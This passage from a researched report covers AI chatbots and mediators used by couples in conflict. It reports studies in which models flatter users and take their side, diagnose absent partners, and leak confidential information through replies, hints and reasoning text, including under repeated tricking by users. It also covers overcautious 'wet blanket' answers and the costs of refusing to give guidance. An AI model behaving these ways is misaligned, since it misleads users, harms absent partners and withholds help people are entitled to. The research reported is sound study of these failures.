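Several conversations can also together reveal a secret that none of them reveals alone. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a test built from such cases. Ruth might ask ChatGPT about rents for one-bedroom flats on Monday and about closing a joint bank account on Thursday. She has never told it that she is leaving her partner, so she may not think there is anything to delete.

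OpenAI provides controls for all this, but they are easy to misunderstand:

- Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.
- Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes future references less likely but leaves the original source in place.
- Turning memory off does not delete past chats.
- A temporary chat never creates memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before it starts.

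Ruth's best protection would have been to use a temporary chat on Monday. By Saturday, she would have to change the settings in front of Owen, who might ask why.

### Shared chats

For a while, OpenAI offered a safer arrangement: group chats that several people could join from their own accounts (*Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, 2025). ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in these chats or create new memories from them. OpenAI suggested using one to settle "a friendly debate with an impartial referee", the role that Chan and colleagues wanted their program to avoid.

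When a user added somebody to an existing chat, ChatGPT copied that conversation into the new group. If Ruth had invited Owen from Monday's chat, she would have accidentally shared her plan with him.

OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* states that nobody has been able to create or join a new group chat since 9 July 2026. People can still read their existing group chats, and those outside the UK can keep writing in them for now. For a couple without an existing group chat, the obvious way to use ChatGPT together is now to share one person's account, where personal memory may be turned on.

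Microsoft's *Say Hi to Coco* describes a chatbot that has a memory for the group and can see everything in a group chat once someone adds it. Microsoft's Copilot assistant can use personal memory in a group, but it first shows the person who made the request a preview of any reply that may refer to that memory, and the group sees the reply only if that person approves it.

A preview would help Ruth if she and Owen were on separate phones, but not if they shared a laptop, where he would read it when she did.

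### What should a joint mediator remember?

A designer who expects both private and joint sessions has three main options. The table applies each to Ruth and Owen's question about the lease.

| Design | What the mediator has in the joint session | Likely advice on the lease | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memories | Only what the couple said in joint sessions | A neutral comparison of six and twelve months | It can't act on a warning that one partner gave privately |
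| No memory | Only the current conversation | The same neutral comparison | The couple must explain everything again each time |
| Both confidences | Joint sessions and each partner's private ones | Possibly a push towards six months | The advice may reveal the secret |

*Harness-MU* (2026) describes an assistant for several users that isolates each person's private context and gives everyone access to a shared space. This is a better safeguard than telling a model to be discreet, because the model can't reveal text it never receives.

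Commercial promises can be less clear. Peaceful Pairs, a mediation app for couples and other pairs, starts a joint session by privately asking each person for their goal, and promises that the other person will never see the answer. It also promises never to show one user's solo reflections to another. Both promises cover what the other person can see, but leave open whether the mediator uses the private answers when it decides what to say to both people. Users should know whether it does before they type anything.

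The strongest argument for letting a mediator hold both partners' confidences is that it might find solutions neither partner can see. Yang and Nyarko tested this with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, the pairs kept whatever deal they reached. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately after they had agreed, then used both interviews to propose a better deal. The new deal replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

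Both sides accepted the mediator's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. People who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who did not. The proposals added details the pairs had left out, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer, and almost never changed the price. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed, because the other pairs had nothing comparable.

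People could safely be candid because of the timing. Before the sale, a buyer who needs the domain urgently should hide the urgency, because the seller could raise the price. Once the price is fixed, the seller gains little from knowing the deadline, so the buyer can propose a quick transfer without harm.

This would not make Ruth's secret harmless. If she and Owen agreed on a lease and the mediator then proposed a clause letting either of them leave in March, Owen would have good reason to wonder why. Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction, fairness and acceptance, so their results don't show how often a proposal revealed something from an interview. The experiment is much stronger evidence for using a confidential mediator to divide chores or plan a holiday than for trusting one with a secret about the relationship.

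Keeping a separate memory for each partner creates a serious risk when one is afraid of the other. If Lena privately tells a mediator that Marcus frightens her, and the mediator can't access that conversation during a joint session, it may encourage her to speak openly in front of him. A tool could use private answers to decide whether to offer a joint session, but keep them out of the session.

Separate memories are the best default for most couples. They preserve continuity with earlier joint sessions, and each partner can still raise a private matter when they are ready.

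### Suggestions that give a secret away

A mediator can reveal Ruth's plan to leave without mentioning it. It might recommend a short lease, ask Owen how he would manage the rent alone, or stop suggesting holidays that fall after February. A refusal can also reveal the plan. If the mediator tells Owen that Ruth hasn't talked about money but refuses to say whether she has talked about leaving, he can infer that she has. The mediator should therefore give the same refusal to every question about what the other partner said in private.

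A strict test of confidentiality is whether the mediator would have written the same thing if Ruth had not told it her secret. A mediator that always passes this test can't use the secret, so Ruth gains nothing by sharing it.

How much a suggestion reveals depends on how strange it would look to someone who didn't know the secret. Ruth may have complained privately that she finds Owen's mother exhausting. If the mediator then suggests visiting his mother every other weekend, Owen can't infer much, because many couples would get the same advice. Recommending a short lease is also fairly ordinary, but it becomes revealing if the mediator keeps recommending one after Owen has explained that a full year would be much cheaper.

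Some newer tests count hints as leaks. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), a test for models that speak, marks a reply as a leak even if it only partly identifies the secret. *MAGPIE* (2025), in which AI agents negotiate with each other, classes harmful hints as partial leakage, on the grounds that they can do as much damage as full disclosure in critical uses.

Hidden reasoning can also leak. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some products show this text to the user. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested whether models would release information only to someone with the right password, and found that the reasoning text frequently revealed the information. If Owen can expand a joint mediator's reasoning, he can read what it considered about Ruth's plan, even if its answer is tactful.

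### How well models keep secrets

No published test uses real couples, but several examine assistants that serve more than one person. Ruzzetti and colleagues created 562 artificial workplace conversations in which an assistant replies on behalf of one employee, using notes from that employee's earlier conversations. The notes mix useful facts with private ones. For example, a note might explain that the employee can't take on extra work because of a chronic illness. A good reply says that the employee can't take on extra work but doesn't mention the illness.

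The researchers compared an assistant's replies to a whole group with replies that only one colleague would see. In both cases, they warned the assistant who should not receive the information. They also tested group replies without a warning, and group replies with strict general privacy instructions. The table gives the percentage of replies that leaked the information.

| Model | One colleague, with warning | Group, with warning | Group, no warning | Group, strict instructions |
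|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 27% | 49% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 23% | 39% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B, a small open model | 64% | 70% | 69% | 58% |

A joint session with Owen is closest to the case with one colleague, because only one person must not find out. In that case, GPT-5.5 still leaked sensitive information in about one reply in seven after a specific warning. Strict instructions made the two larger models leak much less to groups but also made their replies less helpful. GPT-5.5 used relevant information about the employee in 66% of its replies, down from 82%.

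The small models often lost track of who was in the conversation. The larger ones made fewer such mistakes, but many of their leaks occurred even though they could identify, when asked separately, both the people involved and what was private. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) finds a similar gap between recognizing private information and withholding it in four older, small models. A simple classifier could identify private information from each model's internal activity with perfect accuracy, yet the models still leaked in 24% to 39% of 270 scenarios. Teaching a model what counts as private is therefore not enough to prevent leaks.

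Long conversations make the problem worse. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on several tasks. In one, the model guarded confidential records, such as salaries, that some users were allowed to see and others tried to trick it into revealing. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A partner who suspects something may ask about it in many different ways over an evening, so a test with a single question would overstate a mediator's reliability.

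A model can also score high on privacy by being too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3, an open model, scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helping those users, so a model can do well on both.

These figures are only a rough guide for couples, because offices have clearer rules than relationships do and both tests used artificial conversations. Newer models may also leak less. But leaks are easier to trace in a couple. If the mediator reveals something private about Ruth to Owen, he can tell that it came from her. With error rates like these, designers should keep private text out of joint sessions rather than rely on an instruction to be discreet.

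### Chats in court

A court may still be able to obtain a conversation that someone has deleted or kept from a partner. Privilege is a legal rule that lets people withhold certain confidential conversations from evidence. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege in federal cases for what patients tell licensed therapists during psychotherapy. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, points out that people use chatbots for mental health support and legal advice without any comparable protection.

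Arshad (2026), in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*, reports that a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Claude. The notes were about law, not therapy, but the order suggests that a conversation with an AI doesn't become privileged just because the user wanted the kind of help a professional gives.

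Few legal cases have used chatbot histories so far. According to Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, the Washington Post found at least 12 in the United States in two years, some criminal and some civil. Experts warned that these records show a person's thoughts and intentions with unusual clarity.

That clarity could matter in a divorce, which is a civil case. Before a civil trial, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. *Private Thoughts, Public Evidence* (Giannoni, 2026) describes chatbot records as an emerging source of evidence in this process. None of the court orders reported here comes from a divorce, so how family judges will treat such records is uncertain, but there is no obvious reason for them to exempt chatbots. If Ruth and Owen were married and disputed when she began moving money out of their joint account, her dated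 questions to ChatGPT would be relevant.

Courts can also stop a company from deleting data. In the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, a 2025 court order required the company to keep the chat histories of a huge number of ChatGPT users who were not involved in the dispute. OpenAI contested the order, and its general duty to keep new chats ended that September. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* still warns that legal developments may affect how long some services keep data. A user who expects a lawsuit should get legal advice before deleting anything, because destroying relevant evidence can be an offence or damage their case.

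The word "mediator" may lead people to expect more protection than they have. Peaceful Pairs handles this well by stating on its website that its conversations "are not legally confidential". Users can delete their accounts, but messages they sent in a joint session stay in the other person's copy, where a lawyer could find them.

The most reliable defence against a court order is not to have the data. If Google retains nothing from SpeakSoftly, as Chan and colleagues say, a court can't get the couple's messages from Google, but it could still ask the university for them.

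### Redaction on the device

Chun and colleagues suggest that future versions of ConflictLens, their rehearsal tool, redact text on the user's own device, removing sensitive details before anyone else receives it. The current prototype processes uploaded screenshots with OpenAI's models. Chun and colleagues propose redaction in a single sentence and have not built or tested it, so its value can be judged only from how it would work.

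A simple version would find names, phone numbers, addresses and profile pictures in the screenshot and cover them before upload. It should use the same label for a person throughout, such as "Partner A", so the model can follow who said what. The user could check the result and restore anything the advice depends on.

This would remove details that the model rarely needs, give the absent partner some protection, and make it harder for a hacker to connect the messages to a person. But redaction can leave the most private fact in place. Owen's message "Ruth, your sister Anna told me you lost the baby in June" might become "Partner A, your sister told me you lost the baby in June." If the software removed the loss of the baby as well, the model would lack the information needed to work out why the couple were arguing.

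Redaction also does little to protect users from the people closest to them. Owen would recognise the message on Ruth's screen even without the names, and a court would know whose account it came from.

If Owen described the quarrel in general terms instead of uploading a redacted copy, he would reveal less and protect Ruth's words, but the chatbot would have only his version of them. Some of Chan and colleagues' participants complained that when they summarised an argument for a general chatbot, their account lost the argument's emotional intensity and became less objective.

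Running the entire model on the user's phone would protect privacy more than redaction, because the text would never reach a provider. But phones can only run fairly small models, and the small models in Ruzzetti and colleagues' test leaked the most to other people in the conversation. A local model is therefore a good choice for one partner's private reflection but a poor one for a mediator that holds both partners' secrets. If a tool needs a larger model, automatically redacting names, contact details and pictures is worthwhile, as long as designers don't tell users that it makes their conversations anonymous.

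## Inappropriate advice

A conflict tool that protects both partners' privacy can still harm a couple by giving one of them bad advice. Bad advice is harder to define than a privacy leak because people disagree about how couples should live, but four kinds of answer are mistakes on almost any view of relationships. The table gives an invented example of each, with a better answer.

| Failure | The user's message | Inappropriate answer | Better answer |
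|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict from one side's account | "Owen forgot to collect my mum from the station. He's selfish, isn't he?" | "Yes, that was selfish of him." | "That must have been awkward. What did he say when you asked him about it?" |
| A diagnosis of an absent person | "He never apologises. Is he a narcissist?" | "He shows the classic signs." | "I can't diagnose him. What happens when you tell him he has hurt you?" |
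| A confident answer to an unanswerable question | "She took three hours to reply. Has she gone off me?" | "She is probably pulling away." | "Nobody could tell from that. Has anything else changed?" |
| Neglect of danger | "He gets scary when I see my friends. How do I explain that I need them?" | A gentle script for raising the subject with him | "What does he do when he gets scary?" |

A chatbot can avoid giving verdicts, diagnoses and confident guesses by acknowledging that it lacks the information to support them, but this does not protect a user who is in danger. For example, telling a frightened woman that the chatbot has heard only her side is fair to her partner but does not make her safer.

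### Unwelcome advice

Advice can be appropriate even if somebody dislikes it. A chatbot usually needs less evidence to judge the user than to judge the partner. If Owen writes that he read Ruth's diary and asks whether he owes her an apology, the chatbot can tell him that he does without hearing Ruth's account, because Owen has described his own behaviour and people rarely invent things that make them look bad.

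Telling someone to leave a partner can also be right. Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend has emptied their joint savings three times to gamble, promised each time to stop, and now wants her to take out a loan. She may have left things out, but it is hard to imagine a detail from his side that would make the loan a good idea. A chatbot can tell her not to sign and that ending the relationship would be reasonable, but it would go beyond what she wrote if it told her he never loved her.

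A useful test is whether the advice would still hold after the absent partner's most plausible reply. "Don't take out the loan" would hold after almost any reply, but telling Ruth that Owen is selfish may prove wrong once he explains that her mother gave him the wrong day.

### The same quarrel, described twice

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that Owen came home two hours late on her birthday without calling, then went to bed while she was still talking. She asks whether she was wrong to shout at him. The chatbot answers that anyone would feel hurt and that Owen should have called.

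In the next room, Owen opens the same chatbot on his own account. He writes that he worked late so he could take Friday off for a surprise trip, that his phone had died, and that Ruth started shouting before he had taken off his coat. He says he went to bed to avoid making things worse. The chatbot answers that he was trying to do something kind and that walking away was mature.

Neither partner has lied, and each answer would seem sensible to someone who had read only that partner's account. But both now have outside support for their original view. The chatbot might have ended the quarrel by asking Ruth whether she knew why Owen was late, or by asking Owen how the evening had looked to someone who didn't know about the trip.

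*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) tested models in much the same way. It used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The strangers had judged each writer not at fault. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. The researchers gave the two versions separately to 11 models, which had to declare the writer at fault or not. On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of the pairs, with rates ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

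Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test in spring 2026 with newer models and 1,000 of the pairs. They also compared each model's programming interface, which developers use to connect their own software, with the company's chat website, which most of the public uses. The company may add its own instructions on the website. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model cleared both sides.

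| Model | Programming interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models took both sides far more often on the website, so tests that use only the programming interface may make chatbots look more even-handed than they are for most users. The study couldn't identify the cause of the difference. SpeakSoftly and similar tools use the programming interface but add their own instructions, so neither column predicts how they would behave. Their designers would need to run the test on the finished tools.

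These percentages probably overstate the amount of flattery. The models had to choose between two labels and could not answer that neither person was at fault. The two versions also leave different impressions. In one pair from Klem and Peters, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, she went for a "much-needed night" with her co-workers. A fair-minded stranger who read only one version might excuse whoever wrote it. The forum's readers judged only the original posts, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 48%.

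Part of the problem is therefore missing information. Even a model that never flattered users would still lack Owen's side of the story. Developers can train a model to agree less readily, but they also have to train it to recognize what information is missing.

### Why models take the user's side

Sycophancy is easy to recognise when there is a fact to check, as when a model agrees that Nice is the capital of France. Relationship questions rarely involve such a fact, so the model can flatter the user without saying anything false. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user who had been with a girlfriend for two years was pretending to be broke. GPT-4o answered that the user was not at fault, because the pretence seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

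One likely reason models agree with users is the way companies train them. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. Cheng and colleagues examined 10,000 such pairs from a public training set. The preferred answers avoided giving clear guidance 47% of the time, compared with 41% for the rejected ones. They also offered emotional validation slightly more often. These differences are small, but training can amplify them if they appear consistently across many examples.

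Anthropic used a Claude model to grade real conversations with Claude for sycophancy. The grader judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was higher for spirituality, at 38%, but relationships accounted for more sycophantic conversations overall. Common patterns included Claude agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong and helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

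Across all guidance conversations, Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back against its answers (18%) than when they didn't (9%). Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains.

Pushback can explain only a little of the high rate for relationships. If relationship conversations had the same rates as guidance conversations in general, 18% with pushback and 9% without, their extra pushback would produce an overall rate of about 11%, far below the 25% that Anthropic found. Something else must matter more, and the obvious candidate is that a hurt person is describing someone who isn't there.

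A chatbot can change its answer after pushback without being sycophantic. If Ruth objects that Owen had promised to be home by seven, the chatbot should take this new fact into account, but if she only repeats that she's right, it should keep its answer. An automated grader has to distinguish these cases, and Anthropic checked only a small subset of its grader's results by hand.

In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a request affects the answer. They turned 300 romantic problems into 2,400 prompts, written as statements, questions, commands or conditional sentences. Half of the prompts presupposed that the user was right. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash answered each prompt and then the follow-up question "Are you sure?"

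Grammar made no consistent difference, but the user's stance had a stronger effect. After the follow-up question, the models were more likely to accept the user's assumptions and take the user's side, although side-taking increased much less in Gemini than in GPT-5 Mini. The exact sizes of these effects are unreliable because Choi and colleagues' automated graders often disagreed with human graders, particularly about whether an answer had accepted the user's assumptions. Still, the result suggests that Ruth gains little by rephrasing "Owen is selfish" as a question if the rest of her message assumes that he is.

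### Training a model to disagree

Anthropic used its findings to train later models. It identified how users pushed back in the conversations where Claude had given in, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then generated artificial relationship conversations with the same patterns. Claude wrote two answers to each, and a second copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

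Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It gave the new model the first part of each conversation as if the new model had written the earlier answers. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved in other areas of guidance.

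This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to about 12%, because Anthropic chose the test conversations for their difficulty. The company also acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many things change between models. Claude graded answers in both the training and the study, so some of the improvement could reflect answers that match Claude's grading preferences. Ratings by people outside the company would help settle this.

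Reducing sycophancy can have a drawback. According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 5, the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Both results describe the model's general behaviour, so they may not hold for relationship advice.

Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs of answers. When people had not affirmed the writer of a post, the researchers marked the less affirming answer as better. The training made the model less quick to validate feelings and more willing to give clear guidance. But it largely failed to teach the model to question a user's assumptions, which is what Ruth and Owen needed it to do.

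Training against sycophancy could also make a model more likely to neglect danger. A model that has learned to distrust one-sided accounts might ask Lena to consider how Marcus feels when she turns off her location. Anthropic's guidance study doesn't report a test of this. Anyone who trains a model to disagree with users should also check how it responds to people who describe abuse, because their accounts are one-sided too.

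### Willingness to make up

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, began studying sycophancy after learning that undergraduates were using AI to write break-up texts (Stanford University, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues then tested how agreement from AI affects people in a conflict (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025).

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In another, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Participants in both experiments then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their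 behaviour.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other version | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

The effect was smaller for real conflicts, which are more relevant to couples. Half a point on a seven-point scale is modest, but it came from a single conversation. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether anyone failed to apologise. They also compared two kinds of AI response with each other, so part of the effect may be that the critical version made people more apologetic than they would have been without a chatbot.

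Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad, either. Some participants who discussed real conflicts had probably done nothing wrong. The researchers deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts, and not all were between partners. In an abusive relationship, a chatbot that persuades the victim to apologise could do serious harm.

The sycophantic responses mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective. This may be why people became less willing to make up, although the researchers examined it only in an exploratory analysis. Designers could easily have the chatbot ask what the partner would say happened. If the user sounds frightened when answering, that fear matters more than the partner's side of the story.

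### Claims about the absent partner

Anthropic also has evidence of diagnoses and confident guesses about other people. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude models checked the conversations for the risks that the model would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's values with its own, or make decisions the user should have made. They rated at least one of these risks as moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development.

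Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Claude usually created this risk by agreeing too readily, or by giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. Direct diagnoses such as "he is clearly a narcissist" were less common. In one group of severe cases, users asked questions like "does he love me" over as many as 200 exchanges, and Claude called their partners "manipulative" or "toxic" and told them to leave.

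Claude also wrote complete romantic messages for people to send, including emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before sending them. The researchers found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude had written or coached to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many regretted sending them, and some felt the words weren't really theirs. Such a message can be inappropriate even if every sentence is sensible, because the partner takes it as evidence of what the sender feels.

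The 8% figure measures risk rather than harm, and the category includes lifestyle questions that have nothing to do with couples. The figure is also imprecise. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated a mild case as moderate would pass that check and still add a conversation to the 8%. The number of regretted messages is probably too low, because the researchers could count only people who came back and told Claude about their regret.

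Some models guess at motives even when a question is mostly technical. *HelpBench*, the test of privacy and security advice, does not score relationship advice, but when one user asked why somebody had blocked them on social media, some models speculated about that person's reasons. A model also called another user's divorce "contentious", although the user had asked only about security.

### Too much alarm and too little

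HelpBench also found that models can make a calm person more upset. One question described a hypothetical case of harassment in neutral terms, and most models responded with words such as "exhausting" or "absolutely horrifying and traumatic". Models also told users who seemed calm to be "hyper-vigilant".

In a conflict tool, offering sympathy for pain the user hasn't mentioned could turn a question into a grievance. If Ruth asks whether it's normal for Owen to want an evening alone, and the chatbot replies that his withdrawal must be incredibly painful, she may start to see an ordinary evening as a rejection. A check for judgments about a partner would miss this reply because it doesn't judge Owen.

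Other answers understated the danger. In response to a question about stalking, models dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation. Most also explained how to remove spyware but did not warn that its sudden disappearance might provoke a violent partner.

These are examples from the benchmark, which doesn't report how often each kind of mistake occurred. They still show why making a model more cautious in general can't solve the problem, since that would frighten Ruth without necessarily helping Lena. The model has to match its concern to what the user has described. If it can't tell how serious the situation is, it should ask before choosing a tone.

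### Does gender change the answer?

A chatbot might also judge the same behaviour differently in a man and a woman. The four models Prama and colleagues tested did this when judging abuse, but there is much less evidence about everyday quarrels. Klem and Peters don't report their results by gender. Choi and colleagues kept the original speaker in every prompt, partly to stop gender bias from affecting their comparison, but this precaution isn't evidence that models are biased.

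A designer could run a simple test by taking one quarrel about forgotten birthdays, changing only the names and pronouns, and counting how often the model blames the absent partner. The test should include same-sex couples, because a model that treats men and women equally when they argue with each other could still treat two women differently. Until somebody runs this test on everyday quarrels, nobody can say whether a model would treat Ruth and Owen equally if they behaved identically.

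### Why satisfied users prove little

Users generally like the advice that models give them. *Do LLMs Give Good Romantic Relationship Advice* found that people who rated a model's romantic advice were highly satisfied with it. The more satisfied they were, the more reliable and helpful they thought the model was. Their attitude to language models in general also improved. But the study measured people's opinions of the advice, so it can't show whether the advice was good.

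Users can be more satisfied with worse advice. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments on willingness to repair a relationship, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. *Who's in Charge?* found a similar pattern in data from Claude's feedback buttons, where conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

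This is likely, because Ruth rates the answer while she is still angry, before she has acted on it, and without Owen's account to compare it with. Owen doesn't rate it, though he will bear some of the consequences. A company that trained its models on such ratings would be rewarding the answers that worked best for one partner in a moment of anger.

Some users know that the advice may be biased. *Chat, Should I Leave Him* (Tseng and Liang, 2026) draws on 90 prompts from 25 people who use AI for relationship advice, and on interviews with 17 people about how they use it. Users described trying to manage sycophancy and their own overreliance. They had developed informal theories of how the models work and ways of writing prompts to get around the models' limitations.

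This makes users look less naive than the experiments might suggest, and asking a chatbot to argue the partner's side may well produce a better answer. But the study didn't test whether such tactics work. It also recruited people who were still using AI for this purpose, so it would have missed anyone who stopped because the advice went badly.

Expert judgement is a better measure of advice than user satisfaction. Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer (2026), in *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT*, gave a GPT model textbooks, ethical guidelines and other material on couple and family therapy. A 24-year-old woman then discussed her relationship with it for an hour. Twelve experienced clinical supervisors read the transcript without being told that the therapist was software. They rated the therapist moderately competent, with weaknesses in pacing, building rapport and attention to culture and circumstances.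 They thought it resembled an early-career clinician with less than 500 hours of experience.

This was one conversation, and the researchers had excluded people with a violent partner or a psychiatric diagnosis, so it can't show how the model would handle danger. But the method is good because the supervisors had no reason to be impressed or put off by the technology. For conflict tools, it would be worth having the absent partner also read the advice and mark what it got wrong. The user would have to agree, and researchers should offer this only to couples they have screened for abuse.

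### "Should I break up with him?"

Companies have begun to state how their models should handle major relationship decisions. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that when somebody asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think the decision through by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons, rather than give an answer.

Anthropic has a more general aim, that talking to Claude should be like talking to a "brilliant friend" who speaks frankly, uses evidence and admits what they don't know. Claude shouldn't give overconfident verdicts based on one side's account, and its guidance should leave people free to make their own decisions. Unlike OpenAI's rule as announced, this approach allows a direct answer when the facts support one.

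OpenAI's rule would prevent many bad answers, because a chatbot that has read three paragraphs about a boyfriend doesn't know enough to recommend ending a six-year relationship. But the rule works badly for the woman whose boyfriend wants a loan after gambling away their savings three times, because a balanced list of pros and cons would make her situation look more balanced than it is.

There is also some disagreement about whether declining to answer is neutral. Cheng and colleagues count vague or hedged guidance as sycophancy because it spares the user an unpleasant opinion. On general advice questions, they found that models avoided clear guidance 84% of the time, and people 21%. By this measure, ChatGPT could look more sycophantic for following OpenAI's rule. The measure seems too broad for a question like this one, where a human adviser who knew only one side would often be right to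 hold back. But it does identify a real fault when the user has supplied plenty of facts and still gets no opinion.

A more serious objection is that a refusal abandons people who have no one else to ask. HealthDay's *Want a bootlicking yes man* (2026) quotes Cheng as recommending that people not use AI "as a substitute for people" in these matters. That is good advice for someone with a patient friend, but therapy can be too expensive, as McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* points out, and shame can make it hard to confide in friends or family. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned any other source of support. Many of the rest probably had one and saw no reason to mention it, but some must have had nobody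 to ask.

The objection is right about refusing to help, but a chatbot can help without making the decision. Suppose Ruth asks whether to leave Owen because he won't talk about having children. The chatbot could first ask whether anything about telling him worries her. If nothing does, it could point out that she has described waiting two years but hasn't mentioned telling him that she might leave over it. If he doesn't know, she should tell him before she decides. If he does know and still won't discuss it, she has good reason to believe that waiting longer won't change his mind, and leaving would be a reasonable choice.

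That answer gives an opinion on everything Ruth has described and leaves open what only she can know, such as how much she wants children and how much she would miss him. It would also still be appropriate if Owen read it.

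## Prompt constraints

Most designers of conflict tools can't retrain the model they use, because it belongs to another company, but they can write instructions for it. SpeakSoftly's risk plan relies on such instructions to prevent inappropriate advice. Amanda, the relationship chatbot, is GPT-4o with a single paragraph of instructions.

Prompt constraints are instructions in the system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation and that users normally don't see. The model reads this text together with the user's messages each time it writes a reply. The constraints make some replies more likely than others, but they don't guarantee that the model will follow them, because everything else it reads also affects the reply, including an angry user's messages.

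Designers have other ways to control a tool, and each fails differently.

| Control | How it works | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt constraint | The model reads an instruction along with the conversation | SpeakSoftly's instruction to treat most messages as normal | The model overlooks or misreads the instruction |
| Training | A company changes the model itself, using many examples of better and worse answers | Anthropic's training against sycophancy | The lesson doesn't carry over to an unfamiliar situation |
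| Separate filter | Another program checks the text and can block it | Google's harassment filter | The filter blocks harmless text or passes harmful text |
| Interface limit | Ordinary code leaves an action out or prevents it | SpeakSoftly never sends a rewrite automatically | The designer didn't foresee a case |

An interface limit is the firmest of these constraints because it holds regardless of what the model writes. SpeakSoftly has no button that replaces the user's message with the suggested one, so a user who wants the new wording has to type or paste it. If the program could send messages and only an instruction prohibited it, the model would sooner or later send one.

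### SpeakSoftly's instructions

When a user presses send, the model receives the message with these instructions from Chan and colleagues:

1. Decide whether the message is destructive or normal, without writing the decision down.
2. Treat the "vast majority" of messages as normal, including flirting, jokes and complaints about one's own feelings.
3. Follow the principle of "minimum necessary intervention".
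4. If the message is normal, reply only with the fixed phrase "No violent language included".
5. If it is destructive, write the advice for the pop-up. In the Basic Reminder, the model returns a second fixed phrase instead.

Minimum necessary intervention means interfering no more than it takes to prevent harm. The prompts apply this principle to whether the model should intervene, but hardly at all to how much it should say. If the Neutral Guide's model judges a message destructive, it must give the same four-part response whether the message is "You never listen" or a vicious insult.

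The fixed phrase is easy for the software to recognise. Chan and colleagues don't explain how their code reads it, but if the code requires an exact match, one extra word from the model could hold up a harmless message. Apparently for this reason, the Empathetic Guide's prompt forbids additional words and emojis, a rule it calls "our little agreement". A more reliable design would have the model return only yes or no, have the code reject anything else, and ask for advice in a second request.

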